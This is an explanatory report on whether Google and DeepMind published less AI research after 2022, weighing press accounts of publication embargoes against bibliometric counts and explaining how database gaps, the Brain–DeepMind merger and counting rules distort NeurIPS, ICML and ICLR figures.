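# Did Google and DeepMind Publish Less Research After 2022? What Publication Counts Show

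## What does it mean to say that Google publishes less, and why is it said?

For more than a decade, Google has been one of the most prolific publishers of research in artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers published many of the methods behind today's chatbots, and competitors built on them. Since 2023, however, press reports have said that Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, now withhold some of their research. The obvious way to check is bibliometrics, the measurement of research through counts of publications, authors and citations. But "Google publishes less" can mean at least four things, and a count that settles one may not help with another.

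### Google's research groups

Until 2023 Google's AI research came mainly from two teams, Google Brain and DeepMind. The engineer Jeff Dean dates Brain's founding to 2011 in *Jeffrey Dean*, his profile on Google's research site. Brain was part of Google Research, the company's general research organisation. DeepMind began in Britain in 2010 as an independent company, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Neowin's *Google merges its two AI teams, Brain and DeepMind*.

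The teams had different reputations. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) credit Google Research with the transformer, the neural network design behind large language models such as those in ChatGPT. DeepMind was known for AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Alba and Love write that people inside the company tended to see DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products. Outsiders could read about or download much of what the two teams made. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listed among their joint achievements word2vec, which turns words into lists of numbers, and TensorFlow and JAX, free software for building neural networks.

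On 20 April 2023, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2023), told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that DeepMind and Brain would merge into a single unit, Google DeepMind, which he would lead. Google Research remained separate under James Manyika, working on areas such as privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. Because the merger changed the unit name under which Brain's researchers published, figures from before and after it are comparable only for all of Google's research units combined.

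A second reorganisation came in August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to employees from Pichai and Hassabis, announced that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the lab, and Dean would leave to start a new company. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu did not receive the title of chief executive, and that some engineers took this as a loss of independence. A Google spokesperson replied that the lab would keep its research autonomy. The change is too recent to have affected yearly publication counts.

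### The forms in which AI research appears

AI researchers can formally publish a result as a preprint, a conference paper or a journal article. Preprints are the quickest, because researchers post them before peer review, usually on the server arXiv. A conference paper has passed review for a meeting such as NeurIPS, one of the field's main annual conferences. In computer science, these conferences carry much of the prestige that journals have in other fields. Journal articles matter more for work that natural scientists will read, and DeepMind published AlphaGo and AlphaFold in *Nature*.

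Companies also release technical reports, typically alongside a new model. These don't need approval from an outside reviewer, and they can include dozens of pages of test results while leaving out how the company trained the model. Blog posts are shorter. Some announce a single result, and others survey a wider body of work. For several years, Dean wrote a survey early each year summarising the public work of Google's research teams.

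The same work is often published in more than one form. The 2017 transformer paper came out first as a preprint and then as a conference paper, so a careless count includes it twice. Other work appears only in a blog post, so a count of papers misses it.

*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study of AI start-ups by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues. They searched for publications from all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion that existed at some time between 1998 and 2025. They included journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, but only those with a company researcher as first or corresponding author. They found 2,077 publications, a third of them preprints, and more than half of the companies had none. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, pointed out that many AI companies prefer to release their research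 as blog posts and technical reports, which the study did not track. The study did not cover Google, which is not a start-up, but Ghosh's point applies to it too. If a company moves its findings from papers to technical reports, a count of its papers will fall even though it is still making some information public.

### The reported changes of 2023 and 2025

The transformer is much of the reason people would expect Google to become more guarded about publishing. Google published the design in a paper, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models behind ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 surprised Google. Google had patented parts of the technology, but as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla remarked, nobody paid Google for it. The paper has become a standard cautionary tale about companies publishing their research.

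As early as January 2023, in Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023), Hassabis suggested that the industry's habit of open publication might soon have to end. He complained of "freeloaders" who read the published research and contribute nothing to it. The interview also shows that DeepMind reviewed sensitive papers before the reported clampdown. Its internal ethics board discussed whether it would be irresponsible to publish Chinchilla, a study showing that developers were training many of the leading language models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. DeepMind published the study in early 2022, although it was of direct use to competitors. Hassabis said one reason was that others already knew of the effect.

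Later in 2023, The Washington Post reported that Google would now let researchers release AI papers only after the company had had a chance to build the findings into its products. The Post cited people familiar with the meeting at which Google announced the change. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relayed the story, one motive was concern that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Taken literally, the rule only delays papers, but the delay could be long, since some findings take years to reach a product and others never do.

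The more detailed report appeared in the Financial Times on 1 April 2025 and was about Google DeepMind. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described tougher internal vetting and a six-month embargo on releasing finished generative-AI papers that the company considered "strategic". Investing.com's summary of the story, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), reports that researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish, and that the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look bad compared with OpenAI's.

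Researchers told the Financial Times that the company also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Commercial value was therefore not the only reason for stopping a paper. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* distinguishes papers that came out late from those that some staff said they could not publish at all. The difference matters here because only the late papers eventually appear in the data.

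Google DeepMind disputed that it was turning away from publication. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. In that reply, the company did not dispute that the embargo existed.

Both newspaper stories rely on unnamed people, and some of those in the second had already left the company. Former employees may be able to talk more freely, but they may also have left because they disliked the new direction. Hassabis has since said something similar on the record. In January 2026 he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called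 a shame, but understandable. His statement makes it hard to doubt that some restriction exists, but neither he nor the press accounts indicate how large it is.

The reported embargo applied to strategic papers on generative AI, but outsiders have sometimes treated it as a retreat from publishing in general. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the new rules marked the end of an era of openness in AI research, and doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, so it is a poor example of the research the embargo reportedly covered.

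### Four claims that are easily confused

Claim 1 is that Google publishes fewer papers in total. If it is true, the yearly number of papers with at least one Google author should fall after 2022. The fall should appear in more than one database, since any single database may have changed its coverage. It should also last, because a steady embargo alone would lower the count for only one year. Suppose that Google finishes 1,000 papers a year at an even pace and starts to delay 100 of them by six months. In the first year, the 50 delayed papers finished from July to December move to the next year, so the total drops to 950. In the second year, another 50 move to the following year, but the first 50 are published, so the total returns to 1,000. The embargo causes a single dip of 5%, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

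Claim 2 is that Google publishes less relative to the size of the field or of its own staff. Testing it means dividing Google's paper count by one or the other, and the choice matters. Relative to the field, publishing less means having a smaller share of the papers. If Google goes from 200 of the 2,000 papers at a conference to 250 of 5,000, its output rises by a quarter but its share halves. This can happen even if Google withholds no research.

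Publishing less could mean publishing fewer papers per researcher. Nolan cites an estimate by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical talent, that Google DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. Growth at that rate doubles the staff in three years (1.27³ ≈ 2.05), so a laboratory that published a constant number of papers would end up with half as many per head. This ratio is hard to interpret because Zeki compiles its numbers from public information and includes engineers as well as research scientists. Many of those engineers may work on products and have no reason to write papers, in which case hiring them would lower the ratio even if researchers published as much as before.

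Claim 3 is that Google has become less influential, meaning that fewer of the papers other researchers build on come from Google. Influence is usually measured by citations, so if the claim is true, Google should appear less often among the most cited papers of each successive year, regardless of how many papers it publishes in total. The papers compared must be about the same age, because papers take time to collect citations (citation lag). Otherwise, almost any organisation's latest work will look unimportant next to its work from 2017. A real decline could mean that Google is keeping its best papers to itself, or that its rivals are writing better ones.

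Claim 4 is that Google withholds its most valuable work while the total number of papers holds steady. This is frontier work, meaning research on the methods behind a company's most capable models, which competitors could use. Of the claims, this is the closest to what the scientists told the Financial Times. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". The transformer paper had eight authors but would have added only one to Google's total for 2017. If Google had kept it secret, the later history of AI might have been quite different, but no annual count would have shown the gap.

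If claim 4 is true, the totals and shares may show no decline. Any sign would have to come from the kind of work published. There might be fewer papers on how to design and train large language models, and more on medicine or climate. Papers might also appear longer after the products that use their methods, and technical reports might disclose less about training than they once did. Finding such shifts requires reading and classifying papers, which is slower than counting them and leaves more room for judgement. A drop in highly cited papers, as in claim 3, would also be consistent with claim 4, but it would be visible only after citations had time to build up. DeepMind's assurance that it remains committed to publishing does not help to decide whether claim 4 is true, because a laboratory can publish a great deal and still keep back the few papers its rivals would most want to read.

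## How are a company's papers counted, and where do the counts go wrong?

Claims 1 to 3 depend on a yearly count of Google's papers, or of its highly cited ones. To produce that count, an analyst has to choose a source, decide which names belong to Google, find those names on papers, remove duplicates, decide how much credit to give for a shared paper, and assign each paper to a year. Any of these choices can change the result by more than the 5% dip in the earlier embargo example. Two problems matter most for Google after 2022. The 2023 merger changed the label on many of its papers, and around the same time OpenAlex, the free database behind most recent studies of AI publishing, began to lack employer information for many authors.

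### Choosing a source

OpenAlex covers journals, conferences and preprint servers. Its main competitors, Scopus and Web of Science, charge for full access and are stricter about what they include. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, checked 2,032 leading journals and found that OpenAlex had more publications than Scopus for 81% of them. Some of the extra publications are conference abstracts, book reviews and obituaries, which few people would want in a count of research.

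A database can have more papers overall and still have fewer for a given institution. Lovakov and Sterligov compared OpenAlex with Scopus using only the 639 journals for which the two had nearly the same number of papers, so that any remaining gap would come mainly from how each database linked papers to institutions. For 200 German institutions, OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer of these links than Scopus, but the two databases ranked the institutions in almost the same order. They concluded that OpenAlex is suitable for comparing institutions but not yet for evaluations that rely on absolute numbers. If this holds for companies too, OpenAlex is more reliable for comparing Google's output with Microsoft's than for counting Google's papers.

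Scopus and Web of Science are built around journals, but AI researchers publish much of their work through conferences and preprints. Both databases therefore tend to undercount an AI laboratory's papers. Their counts will also fall if its researchers switch from journal articles to preprints, even if the laboratory does as much research as before.

Conference proceedings avoid some of these problems because they list every accepted paper, and authors name their own employers on the first page. But each conference's proceedings include only the papers it accepted, so a company that moves its papers to other outlets appears to publish less.

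Preprints appear sooner, but arXiv doesn't require researchers to enter their employer in a searchable field, and the name is usually inside the document. Magnur and Kejriwal (2026) used a large language model to classify the institutions on AI preprints posted to arXiv from 2021 to 2025. This is much faster than reading thousands of title pages, but a model can overlook a Google author or assign an author to the wrong institution.

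A company's own list of papers can be incomplete, even though the company knows who works for it. Google DeepMind's *Publications* page lists only "a selection of our recent research", 268 publications in total. Thirty of them are dated between 26 October and 8 December 2023. At that rate the laboratory would fill the whole list in about 13 months, so 268 cannot be close to its full output since 2010, even if late autumn is unusually busy. Outsiders don't know how the staff choose what to list. If the staff became more selective, the list would shrink just as if the laboratory had published less.

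Company websites are still useful for papers that appear nowhere else. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative-AI research from five companies and six American universities. They found no papers in OpenAlex from Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, because OpenAlex omits papers that companies publish only on their own sites. They therefore collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from their websites, but relied on OpenAlex for Google DeepMind. Their data would miss anything Google DeepMind published only on its own site, which puts Google DeepMind at a small disadvantage in the comparison.

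The analyst must also decide which papers are about AI. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for titles and abstracts containing terms such as "language model", "GPT", "BERT" or "transformer". This count rises if Google's researchers write the same number of papers but mention language models in more of them, and it can rise even if they write fewer. For its annual AI Index, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) uses a broader, automated classifier that also covers computer vision, robotics and other fields. A count based on that classifier is less likely to rise just because more researchers have turned to language models.

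### Deciding which names belong to Google

Researchers at the company have listed their affiliation on papers as Google, Google Research, Google Brain, DeepMind or Google DeepMind. Databases handle these different names by giving each organisation a code, called an institution identifier, and linking papers to it. OpenAlex uses codes from the Research Organization Registry, a public register that also records which organisations are part of others.

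Searching only for the parent organisation's code can miss many papers. Lovakov and Sterligov give the example of LMU Munich, a large German university. Its main code in Scopus returned 202,000 documents, 15% fewer than the 239,000 found when the codes of its parts were included. OpenAlex can include an organisation's parts automatically, but it leaves out organisations that the register lists only as "related". A change in how the register describes DeepMind's link to Google could therefore alter Google's total without any change in its research.

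The record for a single laboratory can be unreliable too. COKI's *Google DeepMind (United Kingdom)*, a page from an Australian project that tracks open access to research, lists about 1,400 publications from 2002 to 2025. The earliest records are older than the laboratory, so they must be errors. COKI found arXiv copies of only 346 of the publications, surprisingly few for an AI laboratory, which suggests that the record also misses many preprints. Because its code is labelled "United Kingdom", the record may also miss papers by former Brain researchers who work in California.

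The April 2023 merger of DeepMind and Google Brain made it much harder to compare output by laboratory. Suppose DeepMind publishes 300 papers a year, Brain 400 and the rest of Google 500, with no joint papers. Before the merger, an analyst counts 300 papers for DeepMind and 900 for Google excluding DeepMind. Afterwards, Brain's researchers list Google DeepMind as their affiliation, so the analyst counts 700 and 500. The company's total is still 1,200, but DeepMind's output appears to have more than doubled and the rest of Google's to have fallen by 44%.

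Conferences take months to review and publish papers, so some work that researchers submitted as Google Brain came out after Google Brain had merged with DeepMind. Papers from 2023 therefore carry a mixture of old and new labels, and an analyst can't treat that year as the merged laboratory's first.

Adding up the separate labels does not fully solve the problem, because the laboratories wrote some papers together. Suppose that 50 of the papers in the example had authors from both Brain and DeepMind. Before the merger, an analyst who credits each laboratory with every paper it contributed to and then adds the results counts those 50 papers twice, and gets 1,200 instead of 1,150. After the merger, each paper counts once, so the same output adds up to 1,150, a false decline of about 4%.

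The safer method is to search for all the Google labels together and count each paper once. Stanford HAI does something similar in its list of notable AI models, which puts DeepMind's work under Google. But a figure for the whole company can't show whether DeepMind itself became more secretive, because more papers from other parts of Google could offset fewer from DeepMind.

### Finding each author's employer

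The most serious weakness of the recent data comes at the next step, when the database connects papers to institutions. Publishers send information about their papers to Crossref, an agency that registers permanent identifiers for them. OpenAlex collects this and other information, and its software tries to match the text of each affiliation to an institution's code. According to OpenAlex, this can fail because the publisher registered incomplete information, the register lacks a variant of the institution's name, or the software doesn't recognise a name that is there. Each of these failures makes an organisation's count too low, while wrongly matching another institution's papers to it makes the count too high.

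Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues (2024) noted in *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* that several studies had already identified the problem of missing affiliations. Missing affiliations distort a comparison over time when the share of papers missed grows. If OpenAlex instead missed 10% of Google's papers every year, the totals would be too low but the trend would be right.

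Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses OpenAlex, found that papers with no known country rose to 39.3% of AI publications in 2024. It described this as a spike that likely reflects changes in metadata coverage, or how much information the database has about each paper. OpenAlex works out a paper's country from its authors' institutions, so a paper without a country usually lacks an institution too. A search for Google would miss any Google paper with no institution listed.

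Unlabelled papers can have a large effect on published statistics. Stanford HAI includes them in the total when it calculates each country's share of AI publications, which lowers every country's share. It reports that the American share fell by about three percentage points in 2024, to 7.3%. If only labelled papers (60.7% of the total) were counted, the 2024 share would be about 12% (7.3 ÷ 0.607). The earlier share would also need correcting, so the fall may still be real, but we can't conclude from the published figures alone that Americans wrote less, or from a falling Google share in the same data that Google did.

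Jahn (2025) traced the loss in more detail in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, which covers 13.5 million journal articles from 25 publishers, including the largest commercial ones. In a September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of the articles published in 2023 had information about an institution, compared with 61% of those published in 2025. Authors' names had not disappeared in the same way, so a search by name would still have found papers that a search by employer missed.

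The same change in Google's records would hide most real trends in its output. If Google published 1,000 papers in each of the two years, and OpenAlex listed the employer for 95% of them in the first year and 61% in the second, the count would fall by 36%, from 950 to 610, even though output had stayed the same.

Jahn attributed part of the loss to the publishers Elsevier and Springer Nature, which do not share affiliations through Crossref. Wiley does, and its coverage remained stable. But OpenAlex also seemed to have technical problems. In November 2025 it replaced its software with a rewritten version called Walden, and coverage of the same articles fell from 95% to 84% for 2023 and from 61% to 54% for 2025. Only 6.3% of Elsevier's articles from 2025 still had an institution.

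These percentages don't apply directly to Google. Jahn studied journal articles, while much of Google's AI work appears at conferences and on arXiv, and OpenAlex gets its information about those papers in other ways. Google's losses could be smaller or larger. The 39.3% figure is more relevant because it covers AI publications of all kinds, but it doesn't show how many of the unlabelled papers came from companies.

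OpenAlex has since repaired some of the damage. Its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that in early 2026 it restored 23.9 million missing pieces of affiliation text, and with them the institution codes of about 20 million works. OpenAlex also began to let paying member institutions correct their own records. Sterligov objected on the project's user forum that an institution could now get a higher paper count by paying $5,000 a year. Because of these changes, the same search for Google's papers from a given year may return quite different totals in late 2025 and mid-2026.

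Another OpenAlex fault affected papers with more than 100 authors. Fattori (2026), in *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, pointed out that searches by institution covered only the first 100 authors. A search for Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam missed a physics paper with 337 authors because the author from that university was listed after the first 100. Google could have lost credit in the same way for large collaborations that included only a few of its staff. A report by a big Google team would still appear, since many of the first 100 authors would be from Google. Lovakov and Sterligov confirm that OpenAlex fixed the fault in 2026, but older counts may still contain the error.

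Running the same search for other organisations can help reveal missing affiliations. If Microsoft, Meta and Stanford all appear to lose a third of their papers in the same year as Google, the database is the most likely cause. The comparison works best with organisations that publish in the same places, because a university with many medical papers in Elsevier journals could lose far more than an AI laboratory would. The most reliable but slowest check is to read the affiliations on a random sample of the papers themselves.

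### Merging the versions of a paper

A preprint and the conference paper that follows it usually have separate records, often with different permanent identifiers. Removing duplicates by title catches many of these pairs, but authors often change the title after peer review, and then the two versions are counted as two papers. Loose matching merges different papers with similar titles, which makes the count too low.

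Duplicates can also distort the trend if the share of papers posted twice changes over time. Suppose Google completes 500 papers a year. In the first year half of them appear both as a preprint and as a conference paper, and in a later year 80% do. An analyst who doesn't merge the duplicates counts 750 records in the first year and 900 in the later one, a 20% increase that comes entirely from posting habits. An increase like this could hide a real fall in the number of papers.

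Keeping only the formally published versions removes the preprint duplicates, but it also removes papers that exist only as preprints. The undercount is largest for the newest years, because their preprints have had the least time to reach a conference or journal. Stanford HAI gives this lag as a possible reason why conference papers made up only 23.8% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 36.6% in 2013.

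OpenAlex's rewrite changed this kind of count too. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared the database before and after the change, covering all fields and publication years from 2018 to 2024. Records categorized as "conference" fell by 42%, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million, while those categorized as "repository", which includes preprint servers, rose by 540%. Journal records barely changed. OpenAlex had reclassified records and added new ones, which it says include datasets and software. An analyst who counted Google's conference papers with the old version in 2025 and the new one in 2026 could therefore find a steep fall even if Google's output had not changed.

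### Choosing a counting rule

Most AI papers have several authors, often from different organisations, so analysts have to decide how to divide the credit. Under full counting, an organisation gets credit for one whole paper if at least one author belongs to it. Under fractional counting, it gets a fraction of the paper equal to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's ten authors are at Google, Google gets 1 under full counting and 0.2 under fractional counting.

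Full counting is the natural way to count the papers Google took part in. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring how much of the work Google did, although it assumes that every author contributed equally. Another advantage of fractional counting is that the organisations' shares of each paper add up to one, whereas full counts added across organisations exceed the number of papers whenever organisations collaborate.

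The two rules can give opposite trends. Suppose Google contributes to 100 papers in one year, each with five authors, three of them at Google. A few years later it contributes to 120 papers, each with ten authors, four of them at Google.

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full count | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Fractional count | 100 × 3/5 = 60 | 120 × 4/10 = 48 | −20% |

Google contributes to more papers but has a smaller part in each. Without any arithmetical mistake, the fractional count can therefore be used to argue that Google publishes less, and the full count to argue that it publishes more. A fall in the fractional count alone is weak evidence of secrecy, because it may only mean that Google's researchers have more outside co-authors.

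Strauss and colleagues used fractional counting for much of their analysis, which reduced their sample by around two-fifths. They also gave each author a single affiliation. If an author had more than one employer, they preferred the eleven organisations in their study to any other. Under this rule, a researcher who works at both Google DeepMind and a university outside the study counts entirely for Google DeepMind. Splitting the credit between the two employers would give the company a lower figure.

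A third rule gives credit only for a paper's first and last authors. In AI, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. The start-up study by Ioannidis and colleagues used a variant that credits the first author and the corresponding author, the person readers should contact about the paper. Under that variant, the ten-author paper would count as 1 if either of the two company researchers was the first or corresponding author, and as 0 if neither was.

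This rule keeps a company from getting full credit for research that others led. But a start-up that the study counts as having no publications could still have researchers who appeared in the middle of author lists. The study's totals also can't be compared with a full count of Google's papers.

The rule would probably miss some research that Google paid for and directed. A doctoral student who does a project during a Google internship may be listed as first author with a university affiliation. If the senior author is also at the university, the rule does not credit the paper to Google. More such internships would lower the count of Google-led papers even if Google took part in just as many papers overall.

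### Choosing the years

Databases sometimes list different publication years for the same paper. Lovakov and Sterligov explain that OpenAlex generally uses the earliest year available, such as the year an article first appeared online. Scopus uses the year of the journal issue. An article that went online in November 2022 and appeared in an issue in February 2023 would usually count toward 2022 in OpenAlex and 2023 in Scopus. Preprints create the same difficulty because they can come out months or years before the published version. This matters for Google because the supposed break is at the end of 2022. Depending on the date used, papers finished before the success of ChatGPT may count as output from after it.

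Counts also depend on when the data was collected. In *changing counts of papers linked to institutions*, a discussion on OpenAlex's user forum, people who had run the same script three times reported that the number of papers from 2020 kept changing, though they had expected the totals for such an old year to be settled. Comparing Google's 2022 figure from one study with its 2025 figure from another is therefore unsafe, even if both used OpenAlex. All the years should come from the same copy of the database. That removes changes between versions, but not the larger gaps that a single copy may have for recent years.

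Finally, the result depends on the starting year. If Google had published 1,000 papers in 2021, 1,300 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2024, its output would have fallen by 15% since 2022 but risen by 10% since 2021. A series that begins several years before 2022 can show whether that year was typical or a peak.

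## Did Google have fewer papers at the main AI conferences?

Google's share of the papers at the main AI conferences has fallen steeply. The available counts treat Google's research groups differently from year to year, so it is much harder to tell whether the number of its papers has fallen. The conferences that matter most here are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

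### Why conferences are easier to count

An analyst can count Google's conference papers from complete lists of papers and printed affiliations, without relying on OpenAlex. Each conference meets once a year, so there is little doubt about a paper's year. Duplicates are also a minor problem, because a conference publishes one version of each paper and normally rejects work that has appeared at another.

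Sources also agree closely on the total number of accepted papers. For NeurIPS 2020, *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (Yuan, 2020) gives 1,903. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, gives 1,899, and *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,898.

NeurIPS rejects about three of every four submissions, so Google's count could fall because its researchers submitted fewer papers or because they had worse luck with reviewers. Papers are due around May for the December meeting, so most of the work at NeurIPS 2023 dates from 2022 and early 2023. The reported restrictions had little time to affect that work, which makes the 2023 conference a useful baseline.

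The conferences have grown a lot. NeurIPS accepted 1,009 papers in 2018 and 5,290 in 2025, according to Paper Copilot and the conference's fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025). Most of this growth came from more submissions, which rose from 4,856 to 21,575, while the acceptance rate rose from 21% to 25%. An organisation needed about five times as many papers in 2025 as in 2018 to keep the same share of accepted papers.

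### Google's papers at NeurIPS

The longest run of figures for Google is for NeurIPS, but only one of those figures is an independent count of papers. Sergey Ivanov, a research scientist at the technology company Criteo, analysed the papers accepted for 2020. Yuan reports that Ivanov found 169 from Google, 104 from Stanford and 98 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The other counts come from the company's announcements. Petrov (2018), in *Google at NeurIPS 2018*, wrote that Google employees had co-authored "nearly 100" accepted papers, and Google (2019) gave "more than 120" for the following year. Google DeepMind (2023) announced "more than 180". The next year, Google Research (2024) announced "over 120" and Google DeepMind (2024) announced "more than 100". For 2025, Google Research (2025) announced "over 175" for the whole company.

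| Year | All accepted papers | Google's papers | Google's share | Who counted, and what |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2018 | 1,009 | nearly 100 | about 10% | Company; unclear whether DeepMind is included |
| 2019 | 1,428 | more than 120 | about 8.4% | Company; unclear whether DeepMind is included |
| 2020 | 1,903 | 169 | 8.9% | Ivanov; unclear whether DeepMind is included |
| 2021 | 2,334 | no usable count | – | – |
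| 2022 | 2,671 | no usable count | – | – |
| 2023 | 3,218 | more than 180 | not comparable | Company; Google DeepMind only, with workshops |
| 2024 | 4,035 | about 120 to 220 | about 3.0–5.5% | Company; two overlapping announcements |
| 2025 | 5,290 | over 175 | about 3.3% | Company; all of Google |
| 2026 | no usable count | no usable count | – | – |

The gap in 2021 and 2022 matters because those are the last years before the supposed break. Paper Copilot has a page for 2022, but its affiliation data cover very few of the papers. Its *NeurIPS 2022 Venue Overview* shows only 18 entries for the top institution, at a conference with 2,671 papers.

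The company's headline numbers for 2023 to 2025 are 180, over 120 and 175, but it counted different things each year. The 2023 figure leaves out Google Research and includes papers at workshops, the smaller meetings held alongside the main conference, which usually have lighter review. The 2024 figure covers only Google Research, and the 2025 figure covers both Google Research and DeepMind. The fall of a third in 2024 and the rise of almost half in 2025 could therefore come entirely from changes in what the company counted.

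Adding the paper counts in the two 2024 announcements doesn't give Google's total, because some papers appear in both. CAT3D, a system that generates 3D scenes, and Neural Assets, a method for controlling objects in generated images, are in both Google Research's list and Google DeepMind's announcement. The total would be about 220 papers if there were no overlap, and about 120 if Google Research's list already included all of Google DeepMind's papers. The 2025 figure is near the middle of that range, so Google's count could have risen or fallen between the two years.

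The lists also have smaller flaws. Google Research's 2024 list includes two papers on "in-context linear estimation" with almost the same title and the same three authors, which look like one paper entered twice. In the 2025 list, an asterisk marks some authors who did the work while at Google. Some of them may have listed a different employer on the paper, in which case an outside analyst would not credit it to Google.

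The main uncertainty in the early years is whether Google's counts include DeepMind's papers. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists the two separately, with 309 author entries for Google and 152 for DeepMind. If Google's "more than 120" papers for 2019 excluded DeepMind's, and DeepMind had about as many of its own authors on each paper as the rest of Google did, the whole company would have had about 180 papers (120 × 461/309), less any that the two wrote together.

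The same adjustment would raise the 2020 count from 169 to about 250. Google's 2025 total of just over 175 is therefore either slightly higher than in 2020 or about 30% lower, depending on how Ivanov treated DeepMind. These counts don't show whether output fell.

Google's share fell either way. To match its 2020 share of 8.9%, Google would have needed about 470 papers in 2025, far more than "over 175" could plausibly mean. If the 2020 count left out DeepMind, Google's true share that year was higher than 8.9% and has fallen further since.

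### Counting authors instead of papers

Paper Copilot's pages for other years allow a longer comparison, but they count authorships (one author on one paper) rather than papers. The country totals show this, since its *NeurIPS 2023 Venue Overview* lists 5,834 entries for the United States, although the conference accepted only 3,218 papers.

Counting authorships lets an analyst add Google's labels together without counting anything twice, unless an author lists more than one. For example, a paper by one Brain researcher and one DeepMind researcher adds one authorship to each label.

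The site lists authorships for the eight countries with the most but doesn't give a total for all authorships, so the table below uses the sum for those eight as the denominator. The table also includes data from the *NeurIPS 2024 Venue Overview* and the *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, and combines Google with DeepMind in 2019.

| Year | Google authorships | Authorships in the top eight countries | Google's share | Share if a DeepMind entry is missing |
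|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 461 | 5,202 | 8.9% | – |
| 2023 | 727 | 12,159 | 6.0% | up to 7.8% |
| 2024 | 677 | 17,315 | 3.9% | up to 5.6% |
| 2025 | 550 | 26,167 | 2.1% | up to 3.8% |

By these figures, Google's authorships rose by more than half between 2019 and 2023, then fell by 24% over the next two years. This is the best conference evidence that Google's output has fallen since the reported restrictions began, but it has a serious weakness because the site shows only the eight largest institutions. DeepMind had its own entry in 2019 and may still have had one in later years, just below eighth place.

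The last column of the table shows how much this could matter. In 2025 the eighth institution had 439 authorships, so a separate DeepMind entry could have had up to that many, and the company's total could have been as high as 989. In 2023 the cut-off was 220, which gives a maximum of 947. If DeepMind was just below the cut-off in both years, Google's authorships rose slightly. Its share would have fallen from 6.0% to 3.8% even in the most favourable case, where the 2023 figure was complete and the 2025 figure lacked as many DeepMind authorships as possible.

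The number of authorships can also fall while the number of papers stays the same. If Google averaged four of its own authors per paper in 2023 and three in 2025, 727 authorships would mean about 182 papers and 550 would mean about 183. This change is plausible if more of Google's papers are now collaborations led by universities.

From 2023 to 2024, Google's authorships fell by 7%. Microsoft's rose by 8% and Carnegie Mellon University's by 7%, but MIT's fell by 13%, so Google's drop was not unusual. Comparing Google with the other three is a partial check on whether something changed in the data, but it is less useful for 2025, when all three dropped out of the top eight.

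Much of the growth came from China. Tsinghua University went from 321 authorships in 2023 to 859 in 2025, overtaking Google. Authorships from the United States also rose, by 55%, while Google's apparently fell by a quarter. Unless the missing DeepMind entry is very large, Google lost ground to other American institutions as well as to Chinese ones.

### ICML and ICLR

The ICML figures are more recent, and both cover the whole company. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) announced "over 140 papers", and its *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) announced "over 130 accepted papers". ICML (2025) reports 3,260 papers in its main track, while Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026) puts the 2026 total at more than 6,500. Because the conference doubled in size, Google's share fell from about 4.3% to about 2.0%.

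The number of papers may not have fallen. In 2026 Google Research listed six position papers, which argue for a point of view, and four journal papers separately from the 130. If the 2025 figure included such papers, the comparable figure is "over 140" in both years. Even if it did not, a drop of about ten papers would be small, since Google rounds the numbers it announces.

Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026) reports "over 95+ papers" at the conference, again for all of Google. There is no matching figure for an earlier year, so this count can't show whether the number rose or fell.

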